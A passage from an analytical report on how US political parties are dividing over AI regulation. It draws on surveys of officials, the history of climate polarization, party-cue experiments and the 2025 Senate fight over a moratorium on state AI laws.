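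The parties did differ over the form of regulation. The survey distinguished hard governance, in which government formally regulates AI, from soft governance, in which government monitors the industry and offers incentives without formal rules. Among Democrats, 67% preferred hard governance and 33% soft. Among Republicans, 38% preferred hard governance, 53% soft, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves.

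Legislators' opinions also depended on how the technology was used. In policing, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. But the parties nearly agreed about self-driving cars (28% and 31%) and about the systems that recommend news, products and social media posts (53% and 48%). Legislators seem to have judged AI in policing and defence partly by what they already thought about the police and the armed forces.

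These results are tentative because fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats, so sampling error for them is around 15 points either way. A gap as wide as the one on policing is probably real, but the survey could easily have missed smaller ones.

The case studies may understate how partisan early AI policy was, because they include no bills that failed. Party conflict may have stopped some of those bills from passing. Of 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, most funded research, education or further study, and Jacobson and colleagues chose their cases from the few that regulated something. None of the laws dealt with frontier AI or existential risk.

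Jacobson and colleagues also doubt that the early agreement was very deep, and call it a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican could support a notification law because it required little of businesses and implied that the state approved of AI in hiring. A Democrat could support the same law as a first step towards stricter rules, or because nothing stronger could pass. The agreement may therefore collapse when somebody proposes stricter rules.

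Later state laws are consistent with this. In *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025, and argues that they express a growing consensus among Americans about how to govern AI. Yet only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies that develop AI or organisations that use it. Many of the others funded research, restricted government agencies or banned particular abuses such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Agreement on such laws is weak evidence that the parties would agree to constrain AI companies.

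Broad rules can also cause disagreement within a party. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in important decisions. The state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked legislators to rework the law so that it would not hamper new technology. They could not agree on how, and in 2025 they only postponed enforcement until 30 June 2026.

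### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

As AI became more familiar, Republican and Democratic local officials in the US at first moved closer together on whether to regulate it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the party gap halved from 32 points to 16.

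The overall rise is well established, but the narrowing is less certain. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how much the two parties had changed, though their test corrected for a large number of comparisons, which makes a real difference easier to miss. They also questioned different officials each year, so they could not observe anybody changing their mind.

Joe Biden issued his main executive order on AI in October 2023, several months after the second survey. Republican officials therefore moved towards regulation when AI was suddenly prominent but before they had a Democratic president's order to oppose. Their answers may show how officials respond to a technology that becomes alarming before it becomes partisan.

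Like the state legislators, these officials disagreed more about policy than about the effects of AI. They differed most on policies that already divide the parties. On a scale of agreement from −2 to 2, Republicans were about 1.7 points below Democrats on a universal basic income and 1.3 points below on higher corporate taxes, after adjustment for other characteristics. The difference was only about 0.6 points on rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of the officials supported. Advocates who combine safety rules with a plan to tax and redistribute the gains from AI are therefore likely to lose the support of Republicans who might have backed the safety rules alone.

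### How climate change divided the parties

Environmental protection once had fair support from both parties. The League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, has scored members of Congress since 1970 on how often they vote for environmental protection. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) describes a modest gap between the parties in the early scores that had grown very wide by 2015, when Republicans voted almost unanimously against the group's positions. According to *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, which uses the same scores, party affiliation has mattered more and more since the late 1970s.

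Voters divided over climate change much later. Dunlap and colleagues analysed Gallup polls that repeated the same questions between 1997 and 2016, including whether the effects of global warming had already begun and, from 2001, whether rising temperatures were due mainly to human activities.

| Year | Effects have begun: Democrats | Effects have begun: Republicans | Party gap | Human activities: Democrats | Human activities: Republicans | Party gap |
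|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 | not asked | not asked | – |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 | 70% | 53% | 17 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 | 72% | 40% | 32 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | 68% | 31% | 37 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 | 84% | 43% | 41 |

Democrats and Republicans both shifted their views on climate change, though people often describe this history only as Republicans turning against climate science. Between 2001 and 2008, the gap between the parties on whether warming had begun grew by 22 points, 15 of which came from Democrats becoming more convinced. The gap on human causes grew by 15 points, 13 of which came from Republicans becoming less convinced.

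The largest Republican drop followed the election of Barack Obama in 2008. His Republican opponent, John McCain, had held a nearly identical position on climate change, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016). Two years later, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun had fallen from 42% to 29%. A supportive presidential candidate had not been enough to hold his party's voters. During those two years, Democrats proposed national limits on emissions, a severe recession turned attention to jobs, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, campaigned against the climate bill. The share of Democrats who thought warming had begun also fell, by 6 points, which suggests that some of the decline was unrelated to party.

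### Did politicians or voters move first?

Most of the evidence suggests that politicians divide over an issue before voters do. By 1997, members of Congress had been dividing along party lines on environmental votes for about twenty years, yet Gallup found that Republican and Democratic voters were almost equally likely to say global warming had begun. The comparison is imperfect because the League of Conservation Voters' scores, which track the votes in Congress, cover every kind of environmental issue, and Gallup's climate series has no earlier figures. Research on news coverage provides better evidence because it can follow politicians' statements and public opinion over the same period.

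Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism between 1986 and 2014, and used software to track the content of news coverage, including cues from party leaders. Changes in scepticism were associated with these cues, more strongly with Democratic ones. According to Big Think, scepticism among Republican voters rose after Democrats spoke up more for climate science, while changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the cues. Merkley and Stecula conclude that many Republicans were reacting against the other party.

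The order of events does not prove the cause. A climate bill in Congress might prompt Democrats to make speeches and, separately, make Republicans worry about fuel prices. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which people read about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the idea that cues can make some people more sceptical, although reading one message in a survey is very different from following the news for years.

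Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no effect on their views of evolution. Opinion on climate change also varied with the amount of ideological argument people heard from leaders, both over time and between countries. The doubts about climate change therefore seem to have come largely from political debate rather than from a general distrust of science.

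Researchers disagree about which leaders were responsible. Dunlap and colleagues emphasise fossil fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks and sympathetic media, which together promoted doubt about climate science. In their account, this campaign made scepticism normal among Republican politicians and activists. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* quotes Merkley and Stecula as finding "relatively little evidence" that the campaign directly influenced the public in any meaningful way. Writing for the institute, an environmental think tank, they argue that Republicans mostly heard warnings about climate change from politicians they already opposed.

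Both could be right, because the companies and think tanks may have persuaded Republican politicians without reaching many voters. If those politicians then blocked climate laws, Democrats would have become the main advocates of action, and Republican voters would have heard the case for it from the other party.

Many Republican voters, however, were sceptical about the seriousness of global warming before their party's politicians had settled on that position. Gallup also asked whether the news exaggerated the problem, and the party gap grew from 10 points in 1997 to 38 by 2004, four years before McCain ran on a climate policy much like Obama's. Dunlap and colleagues note a wider debate about whether activists and primary voters push candidates towards more extreme views. Magnus, an econometrician, found that social pressure shaped American opinion on climate change much more than the media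 did. Politicians may still have influenced opinion, since people who ignore the news can pick up a party's position from friends who follow it.

### Is AI following the same path?

Voters in both parties were almost equally concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, as they were about global warming in 1997. By 2008 the gap on global warming had reached 34 points, so today's agreement on AI may not last. Both subjects are also hard for a layperson to judge. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people tend to rely on signals from their party on such subjects, often with little regard for accuracy.

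The parties also disagreed about AI remedies while they still agreed about the risks. On climate change, they came to disagree about basic facts. People who dislike the only available remedy have a motive to doubt the problem, so Republicans could come to doubt the risks of AI if the only remedy became a large federal regulator that only Democrats supported. AI may be even more vulnerable to this kind of dispute than climate change was, because climate scientists had reached a consensus that people could check, and AI experts have no comparable agreement about the technology's most serious risks.

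The academics in Colorado seemed neutral, but advocates can't assume that experts always will. Opponents of climate policy, for example, promoted a few dissenting scientists. According to Dunlap and colleagues, the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring fell from 65% to 52% between 2008 and 2010, even though the evidence for warming had grown.

The most important difference so far between AI and climate change is that prominent Republicans want to regulate AI. In early 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, both proposed restrictions on chatbots for children, as Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) reports. Legislators in nearly every state had introduced proposals to regulate AI, despite an executive order from Trump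 discouraging state rules. Democrats in New York and Maine and Republicans in Oklahoma proposed temporary bans on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI depends on. Republican voters can therefore hear the case for regulation from politicians in their own party, which was much rarer on climate change after 2008.

Business interests are also more divided over AI than over climate change. The fossil fuel industry had a shared reason to resist limits on emissions. AI threatens some established companies, as it threatened Idaho's bail insurers, and these companies may ask Republicans for protection. Companies that buy AI systems may also want the developers to carry the legal risk. The advantage of this division may not last. Jacobson and colleagues observe that AI developers have begun to coordinate their lobbying, and technology companies now put money into political campaigns.

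AI policy also covers more separate subjects than climate policy, which is mostly about emissions. The parties could divide firmly over AI in policing and still cooperate on chatbots for children. By June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), state lawmakers had stepped back from earlier, broader attempts at regulation but were still passing rules on chatbots, AI in employment and the prevention of AI-caused catastrophes. Narrow laws give the parties less to fight about, though a series of them may leave the most capable systems largely unregulated.

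## Does a party label change support for AI regulation?

A party label probably changes support for AI regulation, but the evidence is indirect. Experiments on other policies have found that many people move towards a position once they learn that their party's leader holds it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly attaches party names to an AI bill, so any estimate for AI must be inferred from research on other subjects and a few AI studies on closely related questions.

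### Following the leader

Loyalty to a party is hard to distinguish from agreement with its policies. A conservative who agrees with a Republican president about taxes might be following the president or might already have held the same view. Barber and Pope (2019) avoided this problem in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* by using Trump's record of taking both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues.

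BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* describes a survey that randomly assigned about 1,300 Americans to three groups. All three groups gave their views on issues such as abortion, guns, health care and climate change. The first group saw no mention of Trump, the second read that he supported the liberal position (for example, a minimum wage above $10 an hour), and the third read that he supported the conservative one.

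Many people moved towards a position, liberal or conservative, when they read that Trump held it. The shift was largest among strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics. The most striking result is that conservatives moved in the liberal direction at all, since a conviction about policy should have held them back.

People might still resist a cue on issues they care about. Barber and Pope (2023) tested this in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* by surveying 978 people twice around the 2018 midterm elections. In the first survey, people rated how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Several weeks later they gave their positions on the same issues, and each question randomly included a liberal cue from Trump, a conservative one or none. Support for the liberal position scored 1, opposition −1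 and "don't know" 0. The table shows how far each cue moved Republicans, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean a move in the liberal direction.

| Cue from Trump | Republicans who cared "not at all" | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Conservative | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

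A person who switches from opposition to support moves 2 points on this scale, so an effect of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching. Even on the issues they cared about most, a fair number of Republicans came to support a liberal policy because Trump backed it.

Barber and Pope conclude that caring about an issue weakens the effect of a cue that goes against the party's tradition and strengthens the effect of one that fits it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that cues work. The confidence intervals in each row overlap, and people chose "not at all" for only 3% of ratings, so the estimates in that column depend heavily on the statistical model. Barber and Pope also note that they tested only one leader and cannot tell whether people responded to Trump himself or to his party.

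Opposition from within a leader's own party does not reliably stop voters from following the leader. When researchers told Republican respondents that Trump supported a policy and Republicans in Congress opposed it, they followed him about as much as when they were told only of his support. Democrats followed Barack Obama less when Democrats in Congress opposed him, but still substantially. Giving people far more information about the policy, including good reasons to reject it, made little difference in either party. Republicans disagree among themselves about AI. If these results apply there too, Republican governors and senators who favour regulation could lose many of their voters' support on the issue once Trump clearly opposed them.

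### What an endorsement is worth

In October 2025, POLITICO and the polling firm Public First measured in dollars how much an endorsement affects support, by asking 2,051 American adults about two hypothetical laws that would raise or lower people's taxes. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025) reports that only the endorsements differed between versions. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes the experiment as randomised and reports that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra tax for a bill Trump endorsed.

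Republican voters would pay only $27 a month for a bill that Republican lawmakers endorsed if it didn't carry Trump's name, according to the radio station WJBC. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would pay $61 a month for a bill that Democrats backed, but would support one that Trump approved only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month, a difference of $94.

Nobody in the experiment had to pay anything, so people may have overstated the amounts, which are more useful as comparisons. Harris voters responded to Democrats in general about as strongly as Trump's supporters responded to Trump, while ordinary Republican lawmakers had less than half his influence. A Republican senator who sponsors an AI bill may therefore win over far fewer Republican voters than the president could. A cue from the other side also matters, since Harris voters wanted $33 in compensation before they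 would accept Trump's bill.

### How a label can divide voters but leave the total almost unchanged

In a hypothetical electorate split equally between two parties, 70% of each party's voters favour a bill that requires independent safety tests for frontier AI. The leaders of one party then adopt the bill as their own. Support rises to 80% among their voters and falls to 50% among the other party's. The gap between the parties grows from 0 to 30 points, but overall support falls only from 70% to 65%.

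The national figure alone could hide the label's effect, because it would show only a small dip, perhaps within the margin of error. The label would matter a great deal to lawmakers in the party whose support fell. They could once vote for the bill with most of their own voters behind them, but those voters are now evenly split. If the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, its supporters may have lost the votes they still needed. The national figure can even stay the same as the parties move apart. With 80% support in one party and 60% in the other, it would still be 70%, despite the 20-point gap.

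These numbers are invented and, judging by the experiments, towards the high end of what one cue might do. If everybody who moved had previously opposed the bill, a 10-point rise would count as 0.2 on Barber and Pope's scale, close to the effects they measured. If everybody who moved became an opponent, a 20-point fall would count as 0.4, more than any effect in their table.

A party label can also reduce support for a popular policy by more than it can increase it. When 70% of a party already supports a bill, a favourable label can win over at most the other 30%, but an unfavourable one can put off any of the 70%. Polls find broad agreement on AI regulation, so support has much more room to fall than to rise.

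### Experiments on AI's benefits and harms

The strongest experimental evidence on AI regulation concerns the effect of messages about AI rather than party labels. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) publicly registered their predictions, then ran a randomised experiment with 2,142 people, representative of the US population. Some participants read that AI could save energy and help monitor the environment, others read about its electricity use and the resulting carbon emissions, and a control group read nothing. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist.

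Participants rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. Short favourable messages raised the average by 20.5 points, and short unfavourable ones lowered it by 29.4.

Opinions about policy changed much less. On a similar scale, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7 in the control group. Reading about AI's harms raised it by 5.4 points, less than a fifth of the change in beliefs. Reading about the benefits lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The 5.4-point rise is less certain than it looks because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which considers only changes in the predicted direction. The result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in the more common two-sided test.

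The type of policy also made a difference. The favourable messages raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, nearly three times as much as the unfavourable ones raised support for regulation. The favourable messages were specifically about energy use in buildings, so people may have been responding to how closely the message matched the subsidy. Learning how much electricity AI uses is a less obvious reason to want new rules for AI companies, since cleaner power stations might also solve the problem.

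Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. In the party experiments, by contrast, only the name attached to a policy changed. Perhaps people care more about whose side a messenger is on than about their profession. Brodeur and colleagues did not test this, because neither messenger belonged to a party.

### Polls that attach names to AI

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, came closer to testing the effect of a party label in a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters. The poll asked about a bill in Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. When the question named no party, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted states to be free to pass such laws, according to Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines*. More Republicans opposed the bill's aim than supported it.

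A later question set out an argument from each party about adding the measure to the annual military funding bill. The gap between the parties grew to 33 points, with 65% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans agreeing that the measure should be left out, and 44% of Republicans preferring their own party's argument. The party labels could well have caused some of the increase, but the question had also changed in other ways. It mentioned national security and innovation, and described the measure as unpopular in the Democrats' argument. A person could want states to regulate AI and still find the Republican argument about the military bill convincing.

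Pollsters also told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the bill's main sponsors. Of these Democrats, 70% wanted their party's leaders to oppose it, and 61% said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed it. Earlier in the poll, before Trump's name appeared, 47% of Democrats had said they would be less likely to vote for a member who supported the bill.

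The rise from 47% to 61% does not measure the label's effect. The earlier question did not specify the member's party, and it let people choose between being somewhat and much less likely to vote for the member. The same people answered both questions, so they had already been thinking about the bill when they reached the later one. To measure that effect, Demand Progress would have needed to ask a random half of the Democrats the same question without Trump's name. It also never asked Republicans the version that named him, so the poll cannot show whether his sponsorship would have won them over.

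Fifty-seven percent of the Democrats said they would think less of Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, their party's leaders in Congress, if the two supported the bill. This may not mean that the leaders could not persuade their voters to support it, because people are not very good at predicting how they will react to a leader, and few would describe themselves as followers. Barber and Pope avoided this problem by comparing the opinions of people who had seen a cue with those of people who had not.

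Two questions in the poll help to explain why a Republican cue might have a large effect on support for AI regulation. Among Republicans, 61% worried more that the government would regulate business in general too much, but 62% worried that it would not regulate AI enough. Many Republicans evidently do not yet think of AI rules as ordinary business regulation. A Republican leader who persuaded them to do so would be appealing to a belief most of them already hold. Barber and Pope found that people who care about an issue respond most to cues of this kind.

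The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, surveyed almost 6,200 people nationally and in six states. Its report, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, compares reactions to statements by three public figures. Pope Leo XIV said that AI must serve the human good, the Republican senator Josh Hawley called it a threat, and the investor Marc Andreessen said it might be one of the best things people have ever produced. Voters agreed more strongly with the Pope and Hawley than with Andreessen.

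We cannot tell from this result how much the names mattered, because each man said something different. Few people would object to the human good, whoever recommended it. To measure the effect of a name, the institute would have had to attribute the same statement to different people and assign the versions at random, and it doesn't describe doing this. The institute also reports that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who wanted to block state AI laws, a policy Trump favoured. His position therefore did not determine his voters' views, though we don't know how many of them were aware of it. The institute paid for the survey and opposes blocking state laws, so other researchers would need to confirm the finding.

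Political Wire's *Trump’s Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026) quotes POLITICO's finding, from a 2026 poll about candidates for Congress, that endorsements from prominent politicians and interest groups can put off many more voters than they attract. According to AllMind AI's *Poll*, a brief summary for investors, endorsements from groups that want looser AI regulation had this effect, while being linked to stronger regulation could help a candidate. These results concern how AI policy affects support for a candidate. A party label could strongly affect support for an AI policy even if voters would never choose a candidate because of AI.

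*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports surveys in Germany and the United States on controlling what AI systems produce, for instance to make it safer or less biased. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favour of all four types of control in the survey than supporters of other parties, and their parties' politicians tended to take the same view. The study notes that this pattern is consistent with people taking cues from their party, but it is equally consistent with people choosing a party that already shares their values. Only an experiment could separate the two explanations.

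### When the chatbot itself seems partisan

Politicians and activists have also begun to attach party labels to AI systems. Trump often calls AI "woke", meaning biased towards progressive views, and some left-wing activists want people to boycott ChatGPT over the AI industry's political donations. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether such accusations make chatbots less persuasive.

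The participants were 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six questions, such as whether rent control is beneficial or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi and Democrats saw him with Trump. A control group saw a blank screen.

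The researchers measured how strongly participants held the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4. The conversation reduced this by an average of 1.20 points in the control group and 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28% smaller reduction (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning almost certainly had some effect, but the size is uncertain. In the control group, 34% of people completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22% after the warning.

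Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side against an opponent rather than simply ignoring the message. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and no greater among people who strongly disliked the other party. The strongest warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

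The experiment did not directly test support for regulation, because all the conversations were about economics. A person who believes that a chatbot favours the other party might want the government to regulate it, or might fear that the government would make the bias worse. But the study shows that a few sentences accusing an AI system of bias can change how people treat it. Even after the strongest warning, though, ChatGPT kept more than 70% of its persuasive power.

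### Do cues in surveys survive real debate?

There are good reasons to doubt that the effects of cues in surveys would last. The experiments on Trump's cues and on messages about AI measured opinions in the same survey as the cue or message, so they do not show whether people held the same view a week later. A cue also has little to compete with in a survey, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from opponents, friends and the news, and may learn what a policy would cost them.

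Republican voters do not always support what Trump proposes, even when he offers them money. At the Republican convention in September 2026, he promised every adult American $5,000 if his party kept control of Congress. A Reuters/Ipsos poll soon afterwards found that 63% of Americans disapproved, including 4 in 10 Republicans, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Desperate Plot to Stop Blue Wave Backfires Spectacularly*.

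Yet 9 in 10 Democrats disapproved of the same offer, about 50 points more than the share of Republicans who did. Giving everybody the same payment is not obviously right-wing, so Trump's name could explain much of that gap. Nobody polled an identical plan without his name, so its effect is unknown. But a leader's cue can divide the country even when it fails to win over the leader's own party.

Renaming a policy can also change how people answer polls about it without helping the politicians who renamed it. Republicans rebranded the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, as the "Working Families Tax Cuts". In an October 2026 POLITICO poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Damning Poll Reveals Trump’s Desperate Hail Mary Has Failed* (2026), 30% supported the law under its old name and 40% under its new one. But 36% of Americans said they would be more likely to vote for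 a candidate who wanted to repeal the law, and only 20% said less likely. A more appealing name for an AI bill could likewise raise its poll numbers but do little to protect the lawmakers who vote for it.

Survey experiments can also underestimate the influence of parties. An experiment usually presents a cue once, whereas voters may hear the same message from politicians for years, as they did with climate change. Some participants already know where their leaders stand, and a reminder will hardly affect people who changed their minds long ago. DiGiuseppe and Robison saw signs of this among Republicans in their control group, who were already more likely than Democrats to believe that ChatGPT was biased against them, probably because they had heard so many complaints about "woke AI".

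The effect of party cues on opinion about AI will depend partly on what voters already know and care about. In Barber and Pope's 2019 experiment, people who knew less about politics changed their opinions more in response to cues. About half of the voters in the Quinnipiac poll said they did not know enough to judge the people leading AI development, so opinion on AI should be easy to move. But most voters are worried about the technology, and Barber and Pope's later results suggest that people who care about an issue may resist a cue that conflicts with their party's tradition. Neither party has much of a tradition on AI yet, so the first leaders to take a firm position might also shape what their voters later see as the party's normal view.

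## How did AI and existential risk enter party politics?

AI became a party issue in the United States mainly through a fight over who may regulate it. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and some Republican senators, governors and activists helped defeat the proposal. Warnings about extinction played little part in that vote. Many more lawmakers took up those warnings in 2026, by which time politicians had also linked AI to jobs, children, electricity bills and the power of billionaires.

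### Before the parties took sides

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics of the companies also signed, and neither political party had a settled position on the issue.

The first big legislative fight over catastrophic risk took place among Democrats. In 2024 California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set documentation and review requirements for the largest AI companies. The bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models, but large parts of the technology industry fought it hard, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

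The issue reached national politics a year later. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an article in the Israeli outlet ynet based on POLITICO's reporting, dates the turning point to May 2025, when technology companies used their influence in the Trump administration to promote a ban on state AI laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed such a moratorium in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). House Republicans added a ten-year version to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, and the House passed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she would have voted against the bill if she had known it included the moratorium, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The moratorium put nearly 100 state laws at risk,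 according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Republicans held only 53 seats in the Senate, so they needed the budget exemption from the 60-vote threshold, and a plain ban on state laws did not qualify. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that states could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk. The change may have solved the procedural problem, but Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans now objected to endangering popular internet grants as well as to losing state laws they valued.

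The provision was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, an investor and Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also supported it. They argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Axios (2025) noted that Trump himself never said anything specific about it.

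Almost all Senate Democrats opposed the moratorium, as did many Republicans outside the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* also lists the House Freedom Caucus, a hard-line conservative group, and more than 140 civil society groups. Anthropic broke with the rest of the AI industry and lobbied against the moratorium, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the *New York Times*, which reportedly annoyed the White House, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

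Some Republican opponents had a practical reason. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed AI protections for children and would not meet again for two years, so it could not have repaired the damage sooner.

On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the Republican opponents. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of performers' and other creators' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the deal fell apart within a day. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly began calling her office. On the night of 30 June she abandoned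 the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her statement, which explained that the text could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against.

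The count makes the Senate look more united than it was. Once he had lost, Cruz asked his colleagues to remove the provision, so the 99 include senators who had wanted the moratorium. The outcome had depended on a few votes. If all 47 Democrats voted to delete the provision, four Republicans were enough for a majority, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already opposed it. When Blackburn left the deal, Cruz had very little chance of winning.

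The vote is also weak evidence of concern about existential risk. Transformer calls it a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, since Blackburn was ready to accept a moratorium as long as it exempted laws on children and creators. Transformer thinks a moratorium covering only rules on extreme risks, like those in SB 1047, would probably have passed. Nobody can test that, but Blackburn's conduct makes it plausible.

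### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in November 2025, through the annual defence bill. Opponents again came from both parties and included Bannon, Hawley, Newsom and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, according to UnHerd (2025). When this attempt also failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Companies do face many state AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The association estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

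In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft bill that offered both sides something. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

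Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to catch the largest models. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. After Democrats won control of Congress in November, Trahan proposed that the bill override only state laws weaker than its own rules. POLITICO reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The most prominent cross-party bill on frontier AI could therefore become a Democratic one.

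The two parties are closer at the state level. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress in November to handle national and international risks and leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants a similar division of responsibilities. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he objected to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

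### Why the right is divided

Both Republican camps say they want the United States to beat China, but they disagree about whether American AI companies should be trusted to do it.

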